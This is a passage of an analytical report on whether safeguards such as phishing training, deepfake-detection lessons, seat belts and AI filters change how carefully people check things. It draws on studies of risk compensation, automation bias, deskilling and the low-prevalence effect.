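If r, the chance that each recipient reports an email, is 1 per cent, an email to 500 people has a 99 per cent chance of being reported at least once, and an email to ten people has a chance of about 10 per cent. Training that doubled r would barely change the first figure but would raise the second to 18 per cent. A large organisation can therefore get good protection from a few alert people, even if most of their colleagues are no better than average.

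Employees' reports of suspicious emails protect their colleagues best when everyone receives the same email. AI makes it easy to send each employee a different one, so a report about one message may not help the IT department identify the others. Reports also take up the department's time, particularly if training makes people report genuine emails. A bank customer who answers a scam call at home has no colleagues to warn her.

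### Why true things have to count

An employee who deleted every email unread would have passed all of the hospital's tests, because the tests contained only fake emails. People can pass such tests by being suspicious of everything, even if they can't tell fake emails from real ones.

In autumn 2022, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong took part in an experiment testing several ways of countering misinformation. Each participant in a treatment group saw two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, then rated the accuracy of true and false claims on a four-point scale. Among Americans, a fact-check that named the source of a false claim lowered belief in false claims by 0.35 points, but also lowered belief in true ones by 0.11. Tips on spotting misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 without clearly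 affecting belief in true ones. Tips on spotting media bias lowered belief in true claims by 0.10, with no clear effect on belief in false ones.

The Polish results were similar. Both kinds of fact-check lowered belief in false claims, but one kind also lowered belief in true claims by 0.16, as did the bias tips. Nothing had a significant effect in Hong Kong, where the sample was younger. The researchers measured discernment by subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones. Only the American fact-checks improved it, and the literacy tips did not improve it in any country. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, every effect had disappeared.

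Two Facebook posts are very little education, and other experiments with tips have had better results. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, cite a 2020 evaluation by Guess and colleagues in which Facebook's tips on false news improved Americans' discernment by 26.5 per cent. So tips can teach people to tell true claims from false ones, but people who come to believe fewer false claims haven't necessarily learned to do this.

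How much the extra suspicion matters depends on how common fakes are. Let p be the share of items that are fake, g the improvement in accuracy on fakes and l the loss of accuracy on genuine items. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, training helps only when

p × g > (1 − p) × l

which means that p must be greater than l/(g + l). Since most people see far more genuine material than fakes, even a small l can cancel a large g.

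### Learning to spot AI-generated images

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on AI-generated images with no lesson, in a study of 1,200 Americans. Without a lesson, people correctly identified 61.3 per cent of the fakes. Written tips about telltale errors, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections, raised this by 7.5 percentage points, and the same tips with example pictures raised it by 13 points. The other three lessons, which were a game, practice with feedback and an explanation of how image generators work, brought no significant gain.

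Accuracy on real photographs was 84 per cent without a lesson and 80 per cent after the tips with pictures. Geissler and colleagues say that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their test was inconclusive, since the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. If the loss is four points, the lesson improves overall accuracy only where at least 24 per cent of images are fake. In a feed of 1,000 pictures with 50 fakes, a viewer who had taken the lesson would then catch six or seven more fakes but reject 38 more real photographs.

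But the two mistakes are seldom equally bad. A bank customer who wrongly suspects that her son's voice is fake and rings him back loses a minute, while one who trusts a cloned voice may lose £4,000. Suspicion does little harm when it leads to a quick check, but much more when people simply stop believing what they see.

Two weeks after the lessons, people who had received the tips with pictures were still about five points better than the control group at spotting fakes, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect had probably shrunk, though a third of the participants had dropped out, so the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

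Longer training by an expert may avoid the added distrust. In 2024 Kamali and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute session with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and warned them that an odd detail doesn't prove an image is fake. They report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 per cent, mostly because the analysts got better at judging real images.

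Their published coefficients suggest a smaller gain. Half the analysts judged one set of images before the session and another set afterwards, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. The 9 points is the difference between the two halves' improvements, which depends on which set was easier. Comparing trained with untrained analysts on the same images gives a gain of about 6 points for one set and 5 for the other. The same calculation gives about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones. It is still encouraging that accuracy rose on both, but the analysts took the second test straight after the session and nobody tested them later.

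### Does the training match the generator?

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied how training carries over from one image generator to another. Each of the 524 participants saw faces from one of five generators, mixed with real photographs. Half received general training covering all five generators, and the rest learned the flaws of the one whose images they would see. The table gives accuracy for three of the generators when people judged one picture at a time.

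| Generator | General training, before and after | Specific training, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5's image generator (2025) | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

People did best when the training matched the generator. General training did not improve overall accuracy on the GPT-5 set, and it lowered accuracy on the Stable Diffusion set because people mistook more real photographs for AI-generated ones. But general training is closer to what most people can use, because someone looking at a profile picture on a dating site doesn't know which program might have made it.

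Guo and colleagues tested 342 of the participants again after five months and found no significant decline, whereas Geissler and colleagues saw fading after two weeks. Guo and colleagues' training was longer and included practice questions with explanations, which may explain the difference. But they had no untrained group, so they can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the practice people got by taking the test. A third of the participants had also dropped out, and the main follow-up test reused the earlier pictures, although results on new ones were similar.

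The newest generator in these three trials is the one OpenAI offered with GPT-5 from August 2025, which is an old model by December 2026. The results show that people can learn the flaws of a known generator, but not how well that knowledge works on the images people see now.

### Voices

For voices, training seems to help less. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, listeners in a large experiment in English and Mandarin caught about 73 per cent of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand improved this only slightly. Teaching people specific cues also brought modest gains. The survey also reports that people do worse when they have only the words to go on than when they can hear or see the speaker, which is discouraging for efforts to teach people to recognise AI-written text.

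Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, ran an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 voice systems and were told the right answer after each one. Accuracy was 67 per cent in the first five rounds and 71 per cent among people who had played more than 15. It stopped improving after about 20 rounds. Some of that small gain may again be due to selection, because better players have more reason to continue.

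The researchers had run the same game in 2021. Between the two versions, accuracy on fake voices barely changed, from 72.9 to 71.2 per cent, while accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7 to 64.1 per cent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. The comparison is imperfect because the players chose to take part and some of the real recordings came from collections published after 2021. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices. If the decline is real, a campaign that only tells people to beware of cloned voices could make them even worse at recognising real ones.

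A real scam call is harder to judge than any of these tests in at least one way. Bhatti and colleagues point out that most listening experiments use short, neutral clips, without the urgency, authority or emotional appeals that fraudsters rely on. A mother who thinks her son is in hospital may not notice odd breathing or other signs that the voice is fake.

### Can human skill keep pace?

Training helps people use the clues in a fake. If a generator left no perceptible clues, no course could teach anyone to recognise its output by looking or listening. The protection training gives therefore depends on how fast the clues are disappearing and whether teachers can find new ones in time.

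Better technology doesn't always produce fakes that are harder for people to recognise. In Guo and colleagues' trial, untrained people found the 2024 and 2025 images easier to spot than those from 2020, because the newer faces looked too polished, while the flaws in the older ones were small and local. But developers can make the faces less polished, and a fraudster who generates twenty portraits can choose the least polished one. The trial did not test retouched images.

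Average accuracy on fake voices stayed stable partly because the game still included many voices that were easier to catch. Müller and Choong's players caught 74.9 per cent of fakes from older kinds of system, but only 65.4 per cent of those from commercial services and from systems built like large language models. The fakes they caught less often came from systems that are among the easiest for a fraudster to obtain, so the stable average offers limited reassurance.

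Training also always lags behind new generators. To write their lessons, Guo and colleagues had to collect images from each generator, have annotators label the flaws, and choose those that people could learn to see. Someone would have to repeat this work for every important new model and then get the new lessons to the public.

Guo and colleagues doubt that visual inspection will be enough as developers correct the remaining flaws in generated images. They propose that apps show people an authentic picture beside a suspicious one, which would aid human judgement rather than replace it. In their trial, this raised untrained participants' accuracy for four of the five generators, though choosing between two pictures is easier anyway when one is certain to be real.

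Checking a claim through another channel is a more durable skill than spotting flaws. Ringing the son back, for example, works however good the clone is. But the fraudster must not control the other channel, and a web search may not guarantee this. Kamali and colleagues cite 2024 research by Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching online to check misinformation can make people believe it more. Training people to check claims is therefore more useful where banks and public bodies give them a reliable number to ring and answer the calls.

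## Do people take more risks when a safeguard protects them?

The calculations so far assume that people take as much care after a safeguard is introduced as they did before. Gibson and Crooks doubted this when they wrote about driving in 1938. They expected a driver with better brakes to learn how quickly the car could now stop, and then to keep the same relative margin as before. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes them in a review of research on such reactions. Taking more risk because a safeguard has lowered the danger, or seems to have, is usually called risk compensation.

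### Spending safety on speed

A driver who goes faster arrives sooner but is more likely to crash. A seat belt makes a crash less harmful, and people tend to do more of something when its drawbacks shrink, so even a sensible driver may go faster with a belt on.

The same logic applies to checking an AI system's work. Suppose a consultant has a chatbot draft a report, and the errors in the draft would cost her £80 if they reached her client. Every ten minutes of checking removes half the remaining errors, and ten minutes of her time is worth £12. She checks for twenty minutes, which cuts the expected loss to £20, and then stops because another ten minutes would save only £10. If the developer adds a filter that removes half the errors before she sees the draft, the expected loss starts at £40. She then checks for only ten minutes, which again brings the loss down to £20, so the client's report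 is no more accurate than before.

This is full offset, but the filter has still helped the consultant, because she has ten more minutes for other work. David Henderson, an economist who attended the workshop where the best-known study of risk compensation was first presented, makes the same point about cars on Econlib. Driving faster saves time, so a count of deaths and injuries leaves out part of what drivers gain.

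If the filter removed 90 per cent of the errors, the consultant would stop checking altogether, and errors worth £8 would get through. That is better than the original £20, but worse than the £2 that would have remained if she had kept checking for twenty minutes, so her response now offsets only part of the filter's benefit. A very good safeguard can improve safety even if people drop all their own precautions in response, because they then have no more precautions to drop.

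People can also more than offset a safeguard, so that it increases harm. This happens if the consultant believes that the filter removes 90 per cent of errors when it removes only half. She does no checking, and £40 of errors get through, twice as much as when there was no filter. Accurate information about the filter would fix this problem, but not the full offset in the first case, where she knew exactly how good the filter was. A safeguard can also increase harm when the person who takes the risk is not the one who gets hurt. A seat belt protects the driver but not a pedestrian, who may now face a faster car.

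The full offset follows from the assumption that every ten minutes of checking halves the remaining errors. The offset would be partial if the first few minutes caught a larger share of the remaining errors than later minutes did.

Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis*, as Vrolix describes it, holds that the offset is virtually always complete in the long run. On this view, people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it, so only a measure that changes the target has a lasting effect. Wilde's supporters point to Sweden, where traffic moved from the left side of the road to the right in 1967. Deaths fell sharply as people drove with great care, and accident rates returned to their old level within about a year. But this also fits a weaker theory, in which drivers relaxed once they had learned the new arrangement. Wilde's theory is hard to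 test because it includes no method for measuring anyone's target.

A safeguard can even make people more careful. Hoy, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *New Safety Technologies and Vehicle Safety*, model a driver who chooses a level of care, p, to minimise

D(p, θ) × L(λ) + c(p)

In one model of driving, better brakes make an accident less likely, and better airbags reduce the loss if one happens. The driver adds care until the burden of a little more equals the expected loss it would prevent. Airbags always reduce care in this model because they shrink the loss that care could prevent. Brakes reduce care only if they make extra care less effective at preventing accidents. If an alert driver can do more with good brakes, extra care prevents more accidents, so the driver takes more of it. Similarly, a tool that highlights doubtful sentences in a chatbot's draft might lead its user to check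 more, because each minute of checking would catch more errors.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules

In the mid-1960s the US government began to require seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features in cars. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure their effect using accident data from 1947 to 1972. He used the years before the rules to estimate how deaths varied with factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers. He then used that relationship to predict deaths in the years after the rules began, and compared the predictions with the actual deaths.

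Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", as quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did, and accidents that damaged property became more common. Drivers would produce this pattern if they responded to the extra safety by driving faster. Peltzman was more cautious about that explanation than about the death rate, and the abstract of his *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) describes the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

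The result depends heavily on the projection, because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rules. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that a reconstruction of his equations for deaths over time was too unstable to support predictions. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had overlooked data showing that the standards reduced deaths. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data and found little or no offset.

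Crandall and Graham, in a 1984 study that Vrolix covers, extended the data to 1981 and added factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. They found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Peltzman may well have been right that drivers compensated, but the later work gives little support to his finding that they compensated fully.

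### Seat belts and people outside the car

A driver's seat belt can affect pedestrians only by changing how the driver behaves, so pedestrian casualties are a useful test of whether belts lead drivers to take more risks. Several early studies found that pedestrians fared worse. Harvey and Durbin estimated that after Britain made seat belts compulsory in January 1983, casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by 7.8 per cent among pedestrians and 13.4 per cent among cyclists. They did not firmly blame the law for those increases, since a before-and-after comparison in one country can't rule out other causes.

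American states adopted seat-belt laws at different times, which allows a better comparison. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, collected figures on belt use and road deaths for all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. When they ignored lasting differences between states, higher belt use was associated with more deaths among car occupants, probably because people wear belts more where the roads are dangerous. When they compared each state with itself over time, higher belt use was associated with fewer deaths. The estimated benefit almost doubled when they counted only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused.

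If a state's roads become more dangerous, more people may wear belts in response and more pedestrians may die, even though nobody is driving less carefully. After allowing for this, Cohen and Einav found no significant effect of belt use on deaths among people outside the car. They think some earlier researchers mistook this pattern for risk compensation caused by wearing belts.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among car occupants by 5 to 9 per cent, and the main estimates again showed no clear change in deaths among people outside cars. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to populous states, three of their four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state replaced a weaker law with this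 kind.

Riskier driving could therefore offset some of the benefit, but the effect would have to be very large to cancel it. In the period that Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads each year. A 5 per cent fall in occupant deaths would save 1,750 lives, while a 10 per cent rise in deaths among other people would add 500 deaths.

Deaths are also a crude measure of how people drive. In a 1994 Dutch study by Janssen, people who didn't normally wear seat belts drove faster on a motorway when they had to wear one. In a follow-up, new wearers still showed signs of driving faster and closer to the car in front. Drivers can compensate in this way without causing enough extra deaths to detect.

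### Racing drivers

Some economists turned to motor racing for cleaner data, because the same drivers compete on the same tracks as their cars become safer. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) studied races from 1972 to 1993 in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. According to the New Zealand Initiative's *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, they found that drivers crashed more often in safer cars but were less likely to be injured, so the extra crashes offset only part of the safety gain.

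Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, examined a NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents per race increased, as did the danger to spectators and pit crews. As with pedestrians, the added danger fell on people the safeguard did not protect.

A study by Maness, described on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), covers 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013. Maness estimates that drivers become up to 3.8 per cent more reckless when their safety improves by 10 per cent. If that meant 3.8 per cent more crashes, each 10 per cent less harmful to the driver, total harm to drivers would still fall by about 6.6 per cent. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports a full offset in Formula One, where safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number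 of driver casualties unchanged on average.

Compensation is easier to measure in racing, but it is probably also more common there. Racing drivers know exactly what their new equipment does, and they win by going faster. Someone driving to work has much less to gain from going faster and may not know what safety features the car has. The racing results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary drivers or AI users compensate, though they may be a better guide to how companies behave when they compete to release new models.

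### When do people compensate?

Vrolix sets out four conditions that Hedlund proposed in 2000. People are likely to compensate for a safeguard by taking more risks if they notice it, if it affects how they feel or perform, if they have something to gain from behaving differently, and if nobody stops them.

Anti-lock brakes meet the first condition better than airbags do, because a driver can feel the brakes working but may never see an airbag open. On the road between Oslo and its airport, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed 2.2 seconds behind the vehicle in front, compared with 2.8 seconds for other taxis. A Munich taxi company had anti-lock brakes in some of its otherwise identical cars. Drivers with these brakes went faster, took sharper turns and had no fewer accidents.

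The evidence on airbags is more mixed. Some researchers found that insurance claims rose after a car model gained airbags, while others found that drivers took few or no extra risks in response to equipment that only limits injuries. Yet in Hoy and colleagues' theoretical model, airbags are the device that should always make drivers less careful. The model assumes that drivers know how well their car protects them. If many don't, they may respond more to a device they can feel working than to one that gives them a stronger reason to relax.

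Studies of cars on the market are also hard to interpret because people choose their own equipment. Hoy and colleagues analysed 2.37 million Taiwanese insurance records and found that drivers of cars with better airbags were less likely to cause accidents that injured others. Careful people may buy better-equipped cars, so this doesn't show that airbags make people careful.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at 17,002 owners who changed cars between 2011 and 2012. Those whose new car had worse airbags were less likely to go from no claim to a claim, which is consistent with risk compensation. But those who got better airbags did not become measurably more dangerous. About 1 per cent of drivers in the full data had a claim in a given year. If the 17,002 were typical, they had about 170 claims a year, too few to reveal a modest change in behaviour.

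Hedlund's conditions suggest that some AI safeguards will cause more compensation than others. A user may never notice a filter that stops a model from producing dangerous instructions, so she has little reason to change her behaviour. But she is meant to notice a badge that marks an answer as "verified". If she responds by checking less, she saves time on every answer, and usually nobody stops her. To prevent this, an employer could require staff to record each check, though they might fill in the record without checking.

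### Employees who click again

Computer security offers evidence closer to AI, because the danger is deception and the protection is often information. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Each employee received eight fake phishing emails. Only a randomly chosen half saw a training page whenever they fell for an email, for example by entering a password.

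The training seems to have backfired. In the half with the training page, 801 people (about 11 per cent) clicked on two or more of the emails, compared with 647 (about 9 per cent) in the other half. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance. Nobody had to read the page, so the result may not apply to compulsory training.

The reason for the increase is much less certain. The training page told employees that the attack had been part of an awareness campaign and that nobody had installed malicious software. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of respondents who remembered the page said it made them feel safe, and 40 per cent said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some people may therefore have concluded that the IT department would catch their mistakes.

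These percentages come from a small sample. The researchers sent the questionnaire to 1,000 employees and received 151 complete answers, but they don't state how many respondents remembered the page. Even if all of them did, 43 per cent would be only 65 people. Lain and colleagues also did not check whether people who felt safe later clicked more often than people who didn't. They suggest a false sense of security as one possible explanation, but leave open whether employees misunderstood the page or were already overconfident about the company's defences.

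The San Diego hospital trial, which was about as large, found that lessons slightly reduced clicking, so a training page does not always make people more vulnerable. Together, the two results suggest that small differences in what people see after a mistake can determine whether training helps or harms, but they give no reason to expect a large effect either way.

Lain and colleagues also tested warnings placed above the emails, with much better results. Employees who received a short warning clicked 1,427 times, while an equally large group without warnings clicked 3,964 times. But every test email sent to the first group carried a warning, so the trial can't show whether people who are used to warnings become less careful about a dangerous email that arrives without one. AI systems that label some answers as uncertain raise the same problem, since users may assume an unlabeled answer is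 correct.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits*, by Hydari and three colleagues, looks for a similar effect in the records of 19,341 university employees. The university ran 17 campaigns of fake emails between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in their next one 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for those who hadn't clicked. Lasting differences between people explain part of this gap, and perhaps most of it. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that a click raises the chance of another click next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The two figures come from different statistical methods, and the higher one may still include some of those differences.

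The researchers suspect that clicking can embolden people, because employees who clicked saw a friendly educational page and suffered no penalty, which could teach them that clicking is safe. Consistent with this, employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were 8.0 points more likely to click next time than if they had not clicked. The increase was 6.9 points for those who dismissed the page within ten seconds or left it open until it timed out.

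But, as in the hospital trial, people who read such pages may differ from people who close them. Everyone who clicked also saw the page, so these data can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click. No one measured whether employees felt safer, either. Habit may explain some of the pattern, because a click raised the chance of another by 11.1 points when the next email used exactly the same kinds of persuasion, but by 4.1 points when it used entirely different ones. An employee who had become bolder would presumably click more on both kinds of email.

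The effect almost disappeared, falling to about 0.1 points, when the page drew attention to the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and encouraged people to report such messages. The university did not assign the page designs at random, but if the result holds elsewhere, organisations can avoid emboldening people by changing what they see after a mistake.

### Would people check AI output less?

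Driver-assistance systems resemble AI more closely than seat belts do, because they do part of the user's work. In a simulator study by Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, which Vrolix describes, people drove faster with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap from the vehicle ahead. Their smallest gap to that vehicle was also shorter. In other trials, some drivers failed to take over when the system could not handle a situation, but that may be inattention rather than a decision to take more risk.

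None of these studies measured how much less people check AI output when they hear that a developer filters it, an auditor has certified it or a company monitors it. The effect could be larger than it is among drivers. A driver who overestimates the brakes may find out at the next wet corner. Someone who relies on a wrong answer from a chatbot may never learn that it was wrong, and could stay overconfident for years. But many people already check very little, so they have less checking to cut back.

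A direct experiment would need to separate compensation from misperceived safety. To measure compensation, researchers could give some people a more accurate AI system, tell them truthfully how accurate it is, and see how much less they check. To measure misperceived safety, they could give everyone the same answers with the same planted errors and tell only some people that an independent body had certified the system. In both cases, participants would need to lose something when they missed an error and gain something when they finished early, because otherwise they would have no reason to behave as they do at work. The researchers should count the errors that get through as well as the minutes spent checking, since someone who checks less may still be better protected.

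## Does relying on technical controls weaken human checking?

Technical controls can lead people to check less on purpose. For example, a consultant might spend ten minutes instead of twenty checking a chatbot's draft because a filter has already removed half the errors. Controls can also weaken checking without anyone deciding to check less. People may accept a machine's answer without noticing that they have stopped judging for themselves, lose a skill they no longer practise, or miss a danger because the control has made it rare.

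### Following wrong advice

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician diagnosed every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The AI raised average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. Clinicians still made 290 errors with its help, and the researchers attributed 132 of them (45.5 per cent) to automation bias, because the AI got those scans wrong and the same clinician diagnosed them correctly without it.

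The 45.5 per cent makes the problem look larger than it was. The AI had corrected most of the clinicians' other mistakes, so its own made up a large share of the few that remained. Some of the clinicians' changes may also have had little to do with the AI, because people change their minds between two readings of a hard scan. In 1.7 per cent of the 8,000 readings, the AI was wrong and clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one, but in another 0.8 per cent they changed a wrong answer to a right one despite the AI's mistake. On the scans that the AI got wrong, clinicians were right about 77 per cent of the time without it and 67 per cent with it.

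The researchers had shown the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely, yet none of the 20 they later interviewed thought it had misled them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. The interviews point to a problem with this requirement, since someone can know about the bias and still not notice it in her own work.

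Wrong advice sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, and real systems make far fewer errors, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts but not how often this happens in a clinic.

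Sánchez also covers an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an "AI system" or a "human expert". The advice reduced their accuracy by about the same amount in both cases. Part of automation bias may therefore be people's ordinary willingness to take advice. If so, AI worsens the problem mainly by supplying much more advice.

Developers often plan to send people the cases an AI system is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answer adopted it more often than not. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people a good deal on the items it got right, but did not help meaningfully on the items it got wrong, where developers most need a person.

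### Skill without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), her paper on the operators of industrial plants. Operators who only watch an automatic process get no practice at running it by hand, yet they have to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Better automation gives them less practice, so Bainbridge argued that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Similarly, if a filter erodes people's skill, improving it may be a reason to spend more on training, although it was a reason to spend less when their skill was held fixed.

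The best-known evidence from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool to help detect these growths. They compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

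Chance alone would seldom produce such a drop, and the drop persisted when the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and they had no comparison group of similar doctors who never used it. The patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed, and something else, such as the season, may have changed between the two periods.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

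| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. They point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors go back to working without AI.

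The Norwegian result for experienced doctors is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the Polish one, though the two studies counted different growths. But the AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it, in which case their skill had little reason to decline. The less experienced doctors clearly benefited from the tool, but they were also still learning. On average, the first phase came seven months after they joined the study and the last phase 24 months after, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

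Even if the Polish drop is real, the tool could still be worth having. In one randomised trial that Sánchez covers, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If detection rises 14.4 points with the tool and falls 6 points without it, overall detection improves as long as doctors use the tool in more than about 29 per cent of examinations. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different hospitals. Weaker unaided checking is a greater risk in fraud detection, because a criminal can look for the occasions when the tool is missing.

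### When the danger becomes rare

A filter that catches most problems can also make human checkers miss more of the rest, because the remaining problems are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated X-rays of luggage for tools such as hammers. Searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the bags did.

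A baggage screener has to decide how much a shadow on an X-ray must look like a knife before she stops the bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demand considerably more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. Rarity didn't clearly change their ability to tell targets from harmless objects. Small studies reported the largest increases in the evidence people demanded, so publication bias may have inflated the average increase.

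Some of this reluctance is sensible, because if hardly any bags contain knives, a knife-shaped shadow is more likely to be something else. The reluctance becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation for misses, which is that people searching for rare things stop paying attention.

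Suppose an office receives 9,900 genuine emails and 9,900 fraudulent ones, and its staff miss 7 per cent of the fraudulent ones, or 693. A new filter stops all but 100 of the fraudulent emails, so they make up 1 per cent of the emails staff see. Staff would miss seven of them if they stayed as alert as before, or 30 if their miss rate rose to 30 per cent, as in Wolfe's experiment.

The office is still far safer with the filter. Fraudulent emails became 99 times rarer while the miss rate only about quadrupled, so a better filter would increase total misses only if it made people worse at spotting fraud much faster than this. But a manager who assumed the two layers were independent would expect seven misses and get more than four times as many. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control, leaving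 people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

An experiment with 300 emails per person found the same pattern. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails and were most likely to succeed at 1 per cent. One kind of attack can also be rare even when attacks as a whole are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Office staff who become good at catching fake invoices could presumably still miss the occasional cloned voice.

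Laboratory studies may overstate the problem for people who work behind filters. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when participants were told after every answer whether they were right, and few office workers get such feedback. Without it, people in some sorting experiments shifted the other way, and began to include doubtful examples in a category as clear ones became rare. A moderator who seldom sees a fake might therefore start removing genuine pictures.

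The effect also depends on what the filter does. A spam filter removes the targets, but some AI systems settle the easy cases and pass the hard ones to a person. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of which showed a collapsed lung. The methods passed on roughly a tenth of all scans, but between 38 and 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung. Collapsed lungs would be about four times as common among the scans a doctor saw as in the full set, which should reduce the rarity effect.

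Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into two classes. When most of the pictures belonged to one class, people became less accurate on that common class, not on the rare one. The researchers suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their correct answers. If so, telling people roughly what mix to expect may help.

### What a missing warning suggests

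Labels raise a related problem, because people draw conclusions from their absence. When Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines, people considered the false headlines without warnings more accurate than they would have if no headlines had carried warnings.

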